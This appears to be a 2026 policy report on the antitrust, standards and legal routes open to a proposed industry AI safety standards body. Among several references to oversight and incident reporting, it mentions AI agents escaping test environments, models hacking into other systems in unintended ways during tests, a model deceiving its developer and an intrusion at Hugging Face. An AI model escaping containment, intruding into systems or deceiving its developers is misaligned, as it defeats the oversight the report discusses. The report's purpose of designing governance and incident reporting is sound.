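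Congress limited the antitrust risk for standards bodies in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. The act requires courts to judge their standards work by the rule of reason. If a body notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting a project, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, rather than the triple damages antitrust law normally allows.

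To qualify, the body must write voluntary consensus standards through an open process with a balance of interests, due process and a way to appeal. ANSI sets much the same conditions. A SAFA in which AI developers held all the votes would not meet the balance requirement. The act also excludes agreements on prices and any exchange of commercial information that the standard doesn't require.

Even a perfectly balanced SAFA could not pass this protection on to its members. The act covers the organisation and, broadly, its full-time staff. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still face triple damages for anything unlawful they did through SAFA.

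### Agreeing on tests

A shared cyberattack test would probably survive a legal challenge if independent experts helped write it, outsiders could comment on it, and each lab decided for itself what to do about a bad result. The legal risk rises if the labs promise one another not to release a model that fails, because they would then be agreeing on which products to sell. A court might still accept such an agreement if the safety test were well founded.

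Pressure on outsiders would be riskier still. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court let a manufacturer sue a trade association whose member utilities refused to supply gas for burners that lacked the association's seal. Google could fairly safely decide on its own to require a SAFA certificate for models sold through its cloud, but if it did so because SAFA's members had agreed to shut out uncertified competitors, it would be in much the same position as the utilities.

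A shared standard can also discourage companies from exceeding it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. SAFA's members could avoid this mistake by treating its standards as a minimum that each member is free to exceed, and free to advertise exceeding.

### Sharing incident data

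The labs are legally safest when they warn each other about attacks and accidents. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this statement as a model for AI, where it would cover matters such as vulnerabilities, malicious uses and incident reports.

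An incident report can safely explain how an agent escaped from a test environment and which safeguard failed. The antitrust risk grows if the report also reveals to competitors what an unreleased model can do, when it will launch or how much its developer is spending on training. Those details may help an investigator, so the reports could go to independent staff who pass on only what other companies need to protect themselves. The members of Nvidia's alliance should take the same care with their planned incident exchange, because the Sherman Act applies to a group of 120 companies as well as to a group of three.

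### Agreeing to slow down

Each lab may slow its own work for any reason. Felstead argues that an agreement to slow down together could count as a limit on output, in which case a court would not consider whether it made anyone safer. Even under the rule of reason, a safety argument might fail. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

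The labs' legal risk depends on what they promise. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the other labs are told and pause similar work, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. The legal risk is small if each lab decides for itself whether to pause. It would be larger if the labs signed separate contracts with a common auditor, and largest if they made a formal agreement with one another. The promises and penalties that would keep labs to a pause are also what a plaintiff needs to prove that an agreement existed.

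Courts have some reason for their suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on smog control to delay fitting the equipment, and they settled without admitting it. The AI labs say they want to slow the product instead, so that safety work can catch up, but a judge reading a private agreement might have trouble telling which aim it served.

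Amodei says that pacing would ensure companies take enough time over safeguards and have outsiders confirm the result, without halting training. An agreement to release models only after an evaluator has checked them resembles a quality standard, but an agreement to cap how much models may improve each quarter is a limit on output. His proposal to limit the rate of progress comes uncomfortably close to an output limit.

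### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court on 18 September 2026. They claim that the companies reduced the value of their subscriptions by agreeing to slow down, and they hope to represent other subscribers across the country. Their central argument is that the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. None of the companies had responded publicly as of 19 September.

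Most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. They accept that each company may slow down by itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or exemptions.

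On the public evidence, the claim looks weak. Approving of an idea on social media is not the same as promising competitors to carry it out. In his post, Altman committed OpenAI to independent evaluators, but not to slower releases. The July statement asked governments to support a slowdown, which the plaintiffs say they don't object to. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers got less than they otherwise would have, which is hard to prove because it requires a comparison with models that labs might have released but didn't.

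But Lehane confirmed that the labs had been talking privately for several weeks. If the case goes far enough, the plaintiffs could demand records of those conversations, including any about SAFA. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements control its safety, which fits poorly with his clients' complaint that AI might improve too slowly.

### Would an exemption help?

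A July 2026 bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would create a much narrower antitrust exemption than a slowdown would need. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill by mid-September, according to Asianet Newsable's account of a Bloomberg report. The bill would mostly protect conduct that is already fairly safe legally, but it could still help a company whose lawyers worry about triple damages.

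Officials have offered guidance instead. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". According to Mondaq's October analysis, new guidance was under consideration. A lab can also describe a plan to the department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. Neither guidance nor a letter would bind subscribers or state attorneys general, who can sue on their own.

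The White House Accord gives competitors a reason to meet regularly with the president's blessing, and it might make the current administration less likely to sue, but it does not exempt them from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices in the 1930s argued that federal officials had approved of their conduct. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval by officials gave them no immunity, because Congress had laid down how companies could get it.

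The Accord may contribute more to regulatory capture than to collusion. The newsletter AI Central argues that if Congress eventually writes the Accord's internal controls into law, the signatories will already have the staff and committees they need, while smaller developers will have to pay to build them. This is the same problem as the $10 million audit, although Congress could fix it with an exemption for them.

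The Defense Production Act, which Thomas suggested as a basis for an early standards body, offers an antitrust defence to companies that follow a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. The attorney general would first have to consult the FTC chairman, Ferguson, and then find that no option less harmful to competition would work. Ferguson has already compared the labs' requests to "moat-digging".

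Legislation would be simpler legally, though perhaps not politically. Felstead points out that companies obeying a statute that requires them to stop are not conspiring with anyone. By November Amodei was asking for something like this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a federal law that would include testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. Under such a law the labs would not have to agree on a pace among themselves, and it would be up to Congress to answer Gomez's question about who writes the rules.

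## Which standards will governments and formal standards organisations accept?

If Congress takes up that question, it can borrow from several texts besides SAFA's. An accredited American committee began work on a frontier AI standard in June 2026, the EU has had a code of practice since 2025, and six companies have told the White House they will meet to agree on standards. SAFA's founders could try to get their standards accepted through any of these routes, but each has different conditions.

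### The accredited American committee

In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), ANSI invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to help write a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI accredits, runs the project, called INCITS 594. It covers the most advanced general-purpose systems and every stage of risk management, with cyber and biological threats as its main examples.

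ANSI did not say who proposed the project, but the Frontier Model Forum is clearly involved. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in the announcement, and ANSI scheduled him to moderate a session on it in Denver in July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as members of the Forum, therefore have a way to take part in the formal process while they plan a body of their own. There was no public sign of a finished draft by early December 2026.

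INCITS has to follow ANSI's rules on balance, objections and appeals. If a draft required developers to monitor how people use their models, a company that publishes open weights could object, and the committee would have to answer in writing. SAFA's founders have not announced a similar process for outsiders.

Federal agencies also have a legal reason to prefer the committee's standard. Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, they must use *voluntary consensus standards* where practical instead of writing their own. Government guidance on the law sets much the same conditions for such standards as the 2004 antitrust act, so an INCITS standard should qualify and one approved by three AI developers would not. An agency could still choose SAFA's text, but its officials would find that choice harder to defend.

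INCITS and SAFA could divide the work. Under a risk management framework from INCITS, developers would probably identify dangerous capabilities, set thresholds, test for them and act on the results. The framework probably wouldn't list the hacking exercises to use, so SAFA could write those. But if SAFA also published a general framework first, the labs might not bother to adopt a second one from INCITS.

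### The international bodies

INCITS also represents the US on the joint ISO and IEC committee for AI, so its standard could become an American proposal for an international one. Forty-five countries take part in that committee and another 25 observe, according to Roberts and Ziosi.

Besides the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, the committee has published guidance on AI risks, ISO/IEC 23894. In 2025 it added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the firms that certify companies against 42001. This only partly overlaps with SAFA's plan to set qualifications for auditors, because an auditor who can confirm that a lab follows its own procedures may not be able to judge whether the lab's cyberattack test was sound.

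Roberts and Ziosi interviewed people who write formal standards. Because those people have an interest in their own institutions, they also interviewed people from competing organisations and people who have to use the standards. Some interviewees praised the range of countries involved, but many described a process that suits companies with time and money. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with it. Another said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five.

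Each country has one vote at ISO and IEC, but a multinational company can influence several votes by placing experts on several national committees. Interviewees said OpenAI and some other advanced AI companies were nevertheless largely absent. The companies with the most influence over international AI standards are therefore not always those that know the most about frontier models.

The other difficulty is that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. If ISO had started one on the day Hassabis published his proposal, the standard would be finished between January 2028 and July 2029. He wanted the tests updated quarterly, so they would go through 6 to 12 new versions before the first ISO standard appeared. Broader participation can lengthen the delay, because newcomers sometimes reopen questions the others had nearly agreed on.

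Roberts and Ziosi argue against letting newer organisations replace the formal ones, as they did for internet standards, because AI companies, unlike network firms, have little commercial reason to agree on a common rule. Governments already rely on the formal organisations, so these can supply some of the missing pressure to agree. Roberts and Ziosi also think faster procedures would not solve the problem, because such procedures would weaken the scrutiny that gives the formal organisations their reputation and would still be slower than an industry consortium.

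They would therefore leave the detailed specifications to partners such as consortia and government AI institutes. For frontier AI, an international standard might require a lab to test for cyberattack capability with methods that experts accept, and a partner would specify which methods are currently accepted.

This is sensible, but it gives the partner most of the power. If ISO requires "suitable" tests and SAFA decides what is suitable, SAFA controls how strict the standard is. The labs can then cite ISO's name for a test that ISO's members never examined. Formal bodies could reduce this problem by requiring, for example, that AI developers hold no more than a third of the votes in any partner organisation.

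SAFA could also submit a finished document to ISO and IEC. Under their procedure for *publicly available specifications*, an approved outside organisation presents its own text and the national bodies vote on it. An affiliate of the Linux Foundation has already used the procedure for SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, which became an international standard in 2021. The foundation hosts Appia and the Open Secure AI Alliance, so they may have an easier path to ISO than SAFA, which would first need approval as a submitter. Roberts and Ziosi warn that the procedure makes corporate capture easier because the text gets less scrutiny.

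### How the EU turns a standard into evidence

The EU's AI Act states many duties in general terms, so companies need a way to show that they have met them. The strongest evidence is following a *harmonised standard*, which a recognised European standards organisation writes at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that regulators assume it meets the legal duties the standard covers unless they find evidence that it doesn't. Companies can choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show compliance in another way.

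Two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for the Act. Roberts and Ziosi report that they will adopt some ISO and IEC standards directly, but that European experts judged others inadequate for the purpose. So even a standard that ISO has approved may not be accepted in Europe.

The Commission's original request to CEN and CENELEC covered high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but not general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. For general-purpose models, the Act provides for a *code of practice*, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers may rely on the code to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Following the code gives them weaker legal assurance than a presumption of conformity, but it is much easier than inventing their own method and persuading the Commission to accept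 it.

The code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold Thomas suggested for an American FINRA. The chapter requires signatories to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

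A signatory whose new model might help with cyberattacks must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model, and normally bring in independent outside evaluators. It can do without them if the model resembles one already shown to be safe, or if the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. It must then send the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards. Anthropic's own policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but as a signatory it has to assess that risk for models it offers in the EU.

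Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere had all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to show by other means that it does.

On the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

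Some evaluators already use the code as a template. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary frontier developer, is based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, is one of the reported candidates for SAFA's scientific adviser, so SAFA might well begin with much of the same material.

The Commission could not treat a SAFA document as a harmonised standard, because only the recognised European organisations can write those. But under the code, signatories are expected to use state-of-the-art evaluations and can decide most of the details themselves. If SAFA produced a good cyberattack test, a lab could use it and describe the result in its report to the AI Office. If the test were too easy, the AI Office could reject it as evidence. European law does, however, make a separate SAFA rule on safety frameworks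 largely redundant for models sold in Europe.

### The White House Accord

In Washington, the signatories of the White House Accord have promised to write standards together. The Accord asks each company for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
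2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also requires companies to prevent their models from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all done in tests.

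The signatories will also meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Yet the Accord begins by making each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to Zuckerberg's argument against industry-wide coordination. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he has since called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. He may have changed his mind, or he may expect standards loose enough for each company to interpret for itself.

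These meetings could help SAFA or replace it. SAFA's three founders are half of the six signatories. If they arrived with a finished test, the others might adopt it to save time, and SAFA would gain Meta, Nvidia and xAI as users without recruiting them as members. But the other three could also reject the test or insist on an easier one, and standards approved by the president would make it awkward for the founders to publish stricter ones.

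For now the Accord leaves most technical questions open. It establishes no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so six companies could hire six auditors who use six different methods. All six auditors might report that the controls were "operating as intended", and nobody outside could tell which company's controls were best.

CNA (2026) reported the deadlines set at the meeting of 3 December 2026. By 31 December, each company is to hire an auditor, form its internal team and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

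Oddly, the auditors are due in December, a month before the standards they will apply. An auditor hired then could help write the standards, but it would later be checking its client against rules it had helped that client draft. The White House called these "minimum internal standards" and did not say whether all six companies would have the same minimum. SAFA may not have launched by January, so it is unlikely to help with the standards due that month.

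Nobody can sue a company for breaking the Accord. The text says it may eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, but the administration is in no hurry to do so. On the day of the signing, the vice president expressed a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* reports (Robles, 2026). AP also reports that the companies were already taking some of the four steps or had promised to.

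### The government's own testers

CAISI could give an industry test more credibility by using it, or make it unnecessary by publishing a better one. It is part of NIST, which has long worked with standards organisations, but it has no power to stop a release. The best outcome for SAFA would be an agreement in which CAISI checks SAFA's tests and runs the ones that need classified knowledge, while SAFA runs the rest. Without such an agreement, a lab might have to give two organisations access to the same unreleased model, and would quote whichever result it preferred.

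CAISI's position is not very secure, because the Commerce Department created it and could close or redirect it. A 2024 Senate bill would have given its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, a basis in law. A bill with the same name, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, went before the Senate in February 2026. An institute established by Congress would be a steadier partner for a private body than an office that depends on the current administration's support.

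The classified cyberattack test that Trump ordered in June is harder for any private body to use. SAFA could not publish it or include it in a standard, and could run it only if its staff had security clearances. Secrecy also makes it difficult for Congress to build on the government's work. In September 2026 a coalition of organisations asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that legislators needed it because they were trying to turn such safeguards into law (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

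There are good reasons to keep the hacking exercises secret, but they don't apply to the rest of the framework, such as which models the government reviews, how long a review takes and what happens when a model does badly. If SAFA published its answers to those questions and the government didn't publish its own, legislators might copy SAFA's simply because they were available.

Fortune (2026) reported that when Trump signed the June order, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said safety frameworks should continue to be developed "through democratic institutions", with expert and public input. Three months later, OpenAI was planning a private body, SAFA. Critics can judge SAFA against Lehane's statement, although the statement doesn't rule out such a body.

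### State laws

SAFA's clearest route into US law is California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Those frameworks must explain how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A SAFA standard could count as an industry-consensus best practice. California would not require developers to follow it, but a large developer that ignored it might have to explain what it was doing instead.

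Meta could reasonably say that three companies don't amount to an industry consensus. An INCITS standard would be a safer choice for a developer, because it would count as a national standard whatever competitors thought of it.

More sets of rules cover incident reporting, as the table shows. The alliance's draft is voluntary, while the others are laws or, in the EU's case, a way of complying with one.

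| Rule | Who gets the first report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **EU code of practice** | The Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| **California's SB 53** | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours to an appropriate authority |
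| **New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027** | The state | 72 hours |
| **The alliance's SAFE draft** | The exchange | 4 business days |

SAFA could usefully add a wider definition of an incident, but a fifth deadline would help nobody. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would not meet that condition, although California might still require a report if a model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. SAFA's members could agree to report every unauthorised intrusion, using the form and deadline that the strictest law already requires.

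Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315, so someone will have to decide who is a competent auditor. If the state leaves that decision to the market, a SAFA certificate could become the usual qualification almost by default. If the state writes its own requirements, SAFA would do better to adopt them than to compete with them.

Two California bills from 2025 take different approaches. AB 1405 would create a public register that AI auditors must join and a way for people to report misconduct. Enrolling doesn't prove that an auditor is competent, so the register could work alongside certification by SAFA. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models.

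SB 813's approach would suit SAFA, perhaps too well, because the labs would gain legal protection by passing tests written by a body they had founded. If the attorney general designated several organisations, the labs could also choose the one with the easiest tests. The attorney general would need to refuse or withdraw designations often enough to make the threat credible, and would need staff who understand the tests to do so.

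The federal government may stop the states from doing much of this. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to draft a law that would override many state AI laws, and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court (Payne 2025, *White House Executive Order*). An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so Congress would have to pass the law. The order excluded some subjects from the proposed law, including how state governments buy and use AI. Even if Congress overrode SB 53 and SB 315, California or Illinois might still refuse to buy a model without a certificate, and could specify whose certificates they accept.

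### What Congress might require

On 30 November 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing by the government or licensed third parties. One of SAFA's three founders is therefore asking the government to use powers that SAFA lacks.

SAFA's role would depend on who ran the mandatory tests. If CAISI ran them, the labs wouldn't need SAFA to test anything, though CAISI might use SAFA's exercises. If licensed companies ran them, an agency would have to decide which ones to license. It could accept SAFA's certification of auditors, as the US workplace safety agency relies partly on ISO/IEC standards when it recognises private laboratories. If the agency set its own conditions instead, SAFA's certification would be worth little.

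SAFA might also apply for a licence itself. An agency should be wary of granting one while AI developers fund SAFA and choose its leaders. The agency could require SAFA to have a majority of independent board members, as Hassabis suggested for his version. It would also have to assign testers to labs, or at least limit how often a lab can change them, to keep labs from choosing the most lenient one.

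The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July with mandatory audits, would raise the same question about who may carry them out. Anthropic's draft would let officials ask a judge to halt a dangerous model, but they would need evidence that a court will accept. A standard test would help even if no law mentioned SAFA, because both sides could argue about the result instead of how to test the model. But a judge would probably give more weight to a test that outsiders had reviewed than to one the defendant had helped write.

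### The Paris call

Outside the US, governments have made commitments that look much like SAFA's plan. Twenty-one countries and the EU issued a joint statement in September 2026. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants in Paris and online, including leaders from seven AI companies. By the next day, six governments, ten companies and four non-profit groups had signed the resulting Paris call.

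The signatories promised to set up a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). It would build on the work of an existing international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers, and loss of control. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

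The repository could matter more than the rest of the call. If the labs published their scores in a common format, a bank could compare models without trusting any one certificate, and researchers could see which tests were too easy. SAFA could supply the format, since its founders will have to agree on one. But the results most useful to the public, such as how far a model got in breaking into a hospital's network, are also the ones a lab could most easily call sensitive, so someone other than the lab would have to decide whether to withhold them.

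Governments promised to give whistleblowers secure channels and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. A private standards body cannot do either. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) quotes a post in which Macron summarised the first priority as "independent, public assessment". SAFA's reported plan includes independent testers but does not so far require labs to publish the testers' findings.

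The French presidency gave no timetable and no sanctions, Libnanews (2026) notes. The list of signatories also has large gaps. Leaders from Britain and Japan took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, but NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as government signatories. The companies divide in a different way from the coalitions described earlier:

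| Company | EU code of practice (August 2025) | White House Accord (29 September 2026) | Paris call (10 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Anthropic** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Google** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Microsoft** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Mistral** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Cohere** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Amazon** | Yes | No | No |
| **xAI** | Safety and security chapter only | Yes | No |
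| **Meta** | No | Yes | No |
| **Nvidia** | No | Yes | No |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three documents. A single "No" is weak evidence of a company's views, since the company may not have been invited to sign, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing the Accord. Seven of the ten companies accepted the EU's code in full, more than signed either of the other two documents, even though only the code is enforced with fines. This is probably because these companies had to obey the Act whether they signed or not, and the code was the easiest way to show that they did. A SAFA certificate would probably spread for the same reason if a law or a large customer accepted it as proof of something that companies already had to prove.

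By signing, Cohere accepted a common framework for evaluation that governments were helping to set up, even though its chief executive had called the three labs' talks a cartel. This fits his stated complaint, which was about who writes the rules. If SAFA wants companies like Cohere to accept its tests, it would do well to offer the tests to the international network and let government institutes revise them.

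Britain intends to prioritise AI when it chairs the G20 in 2027, and wants to advance international standards there. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation but said countries could supervise models in different ways. The two aims are compatible if governments agree on a test and let each country decide the consequences. The same bad result on a cyberattack test could then lead to a fine in the EU, a lost government contract in the US and a warning in Japan.

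## What would make an industry safety standard legitimate?

If a developer can be fined in the EU and lose a contract in the US because of a bad result on one cyberattack test, whoever wrote the test has power over companies, and neither those companies nor the hospitals and banks that depend on the test chose them. Whether all these people should accept that power is a question of *legitimacy*. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, gave two grounds for accepting a decision: the people it affects had a say in it, or it solves their problems. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added a third, the quality of the decision-making procedure. A frontier AI standard can therefore be judged by whether those affected took part, whether the procedure was fair and open, and whether the result protects people.

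Success on one count can partly make up for failure on another. Few people care who sits on a fire safety committee if its rules prevent fires. But Schmidt argued that procedure differs from the other two. Secrecy or bias can discredit even a rule that works, but a fair procedure can't make up for a rule that protects nobody.

### Tests an outsider can apply

ANSI's rulebook turns these ideas into four requirements an outsider can check: openness, balance, consensus and a right of appeal. An interested outsider can also ask for the name, affiliation and interest category of everyone on the voting panel, and who sponsors the members serving in a personal capacity. In a reply to comments on its rules, ANSI explained that sponsorship matters because even independent experts represent an interest, and "someone is paying for their participation".

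In 2000, a WTO committee agreed on six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence (not duplicating other bodies' work), and attention to developing countries. The principles have legal weight because WTO members must normally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. In 2012, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to count the tuna-labelling rules of a dolphin protection agreement as an international standard because countries could join the agreement only by invitation. A body that screens its applicants, as the Open Secure AI Alliance does, could face the same objection.

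ANSI's limit of a third of the seats for any one interest on a safety standards panel is flexible. ANSI describes it as the historical criterion. A panel that exceeds it has to look for members from other groups, unless ANSI has approved another definition of balance. ANSI also doesn't require a test for dominance by one interest unless an interested party claims dominance in writing.

On a 12-seat committee, the limit allows AI developers four seats. In ANSI's example of a voting rule, abstentions count towards the required majority turnout but are excluded when calculating the two-thirds needed for approval. If all 12 members vote, the eight others have exactly two-thirds and can pass a standard that every developer opposes. If one of the eight abstains, the vote is seven to four, or 64 per cent, and the developers block the standard.

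Low turnout helps the developers even more. Suppose five of the other members don't vote, one abstains and two vote no. The four developers then have exactly two-thirds of the votes, enough to pass any standard they agree on. This is a realistic danger because hospitals and consumer groups have less staff time for committees than AI companies do. The committee would still have to try to resolve the two objections, and the objectors could appeal if it broke its procedures.

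How the committee defines its interest categories matters as much as how it counts seats and votes. If it treated developers of closed models and developers of open models as separate interests, each could have four seats, and together they could approve any standard with no other votes. Both groups want to release models, though they disagree about a lot, including open weights. ANSI forbids creating categories in order to avoid the balance requirement, so a hospital would have good grounds to object to the split.

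### Three efforts compared

The table applies these tests to SAFA, the Open Secure AI Alliance and the accredited INCITS project, as of early December 2026.

| Test | SAFA, as reported | Open Secure AI Alliance | INCITS project |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may take part** | Undecided | Organisations that the Linux Foundation approves; criteria not published | Anyone with a direct and material interest |
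| **Limit on developers' votes** | Not published | Not published | One-third is ANSI's usual criterion; the committee's actual make-up is not published |
| **How it reaches decisions** | Not published | Not published | A documented vote to show consensus |
| **Public comment on drafts** | Not published | Yes, on its draft rules for incident reports | Required |
| **Right of appeal** | Not published | Not published | Required |
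| **Evidence that the result protects people** | No standard yet | Some tools in use; reporting rules untried | No draft published |

The INCITS project is clearly ahead on procedure, mostly because it has to follow ANSI's rules. SAFA's founders haven't launched it yet and could still copy those rules, so its blanks aren't failures. The alliance's blanks are harder to excuse because it has been admitting and screening members since the summer and could quickly publish its admission criteria.

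### Open bodies with weak rules, closed groups with strong ones

None of the procedural tests shows that a standard works. In 2005 ISO, where national bodies vote, included a method called Dual EC, which the US National Security Agency had promoted, in a standard for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that whoever had chosen the method's constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. NIST, which had also adopted Dual EC, didn't withdraw its recommendation until 2014. An influential participant had gotten a dangerous design through the formal procedure, and most voters probably lacked the expertise to notice.

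A closed group sometimes does better. IBM designed an earlier encryption standard, DES, in the 1970s with secret advice from the NSA. Neither would explain some of the design choices, so critics suspected sabotage. Around 1990, academics published a powerful way of breaking codes and found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM's designers had known about the attack since 1974 and had strengthened DES against it.

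But for some fifteen years, outsiders couldn't tell whether DES had been expertly designed or sabotaged. The critics were also right that its key was too short, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine broke it in under three days. Outsiders could have the same trouble judging SAFA's tests if it keeps its hacking exercises secret, as Hassabis proposed for his version. The tests might be excellent, but the public would have to take somebody's word for it, most likely an auditor's.

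### Who pays the auditor

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, has gone further than most evaluators to keep its funding separate from the labs. It is funded mainly by donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. However, it makes heavy use of free access to the labs' models, which a lab could in theory withdraw after an unwelcome report.

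Donors can have interests too. METR's supporters include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. There is no sign that this has influenced METR's work, but a strict standard would cover an auditor's links to an AI company's investors as well as to its employees.

Donations are also a small and uncertain source of money. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was roughly $5 million an hour.

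Companies can easily afford to pay for their own audits. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. That is unusually candid, but the evaluator still depends on the company it evaluates for payment.

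Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but since a partnership announced in December 2025, it has also had a substantial business helping other companies use Anthropic's models, and a harsh evaluation could hurt that business.

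Financial auditors had a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. A comparable rule for AI might make Accenture choose between evaluating Anthropic and building a business on its models.

Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluation. Nvidia, which is buying Hugging Face, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If both deals go through in full, Nvidia, as Hugging Face's parent company, would hold the kind of stake that Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't have.

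### What auditors may see and publish

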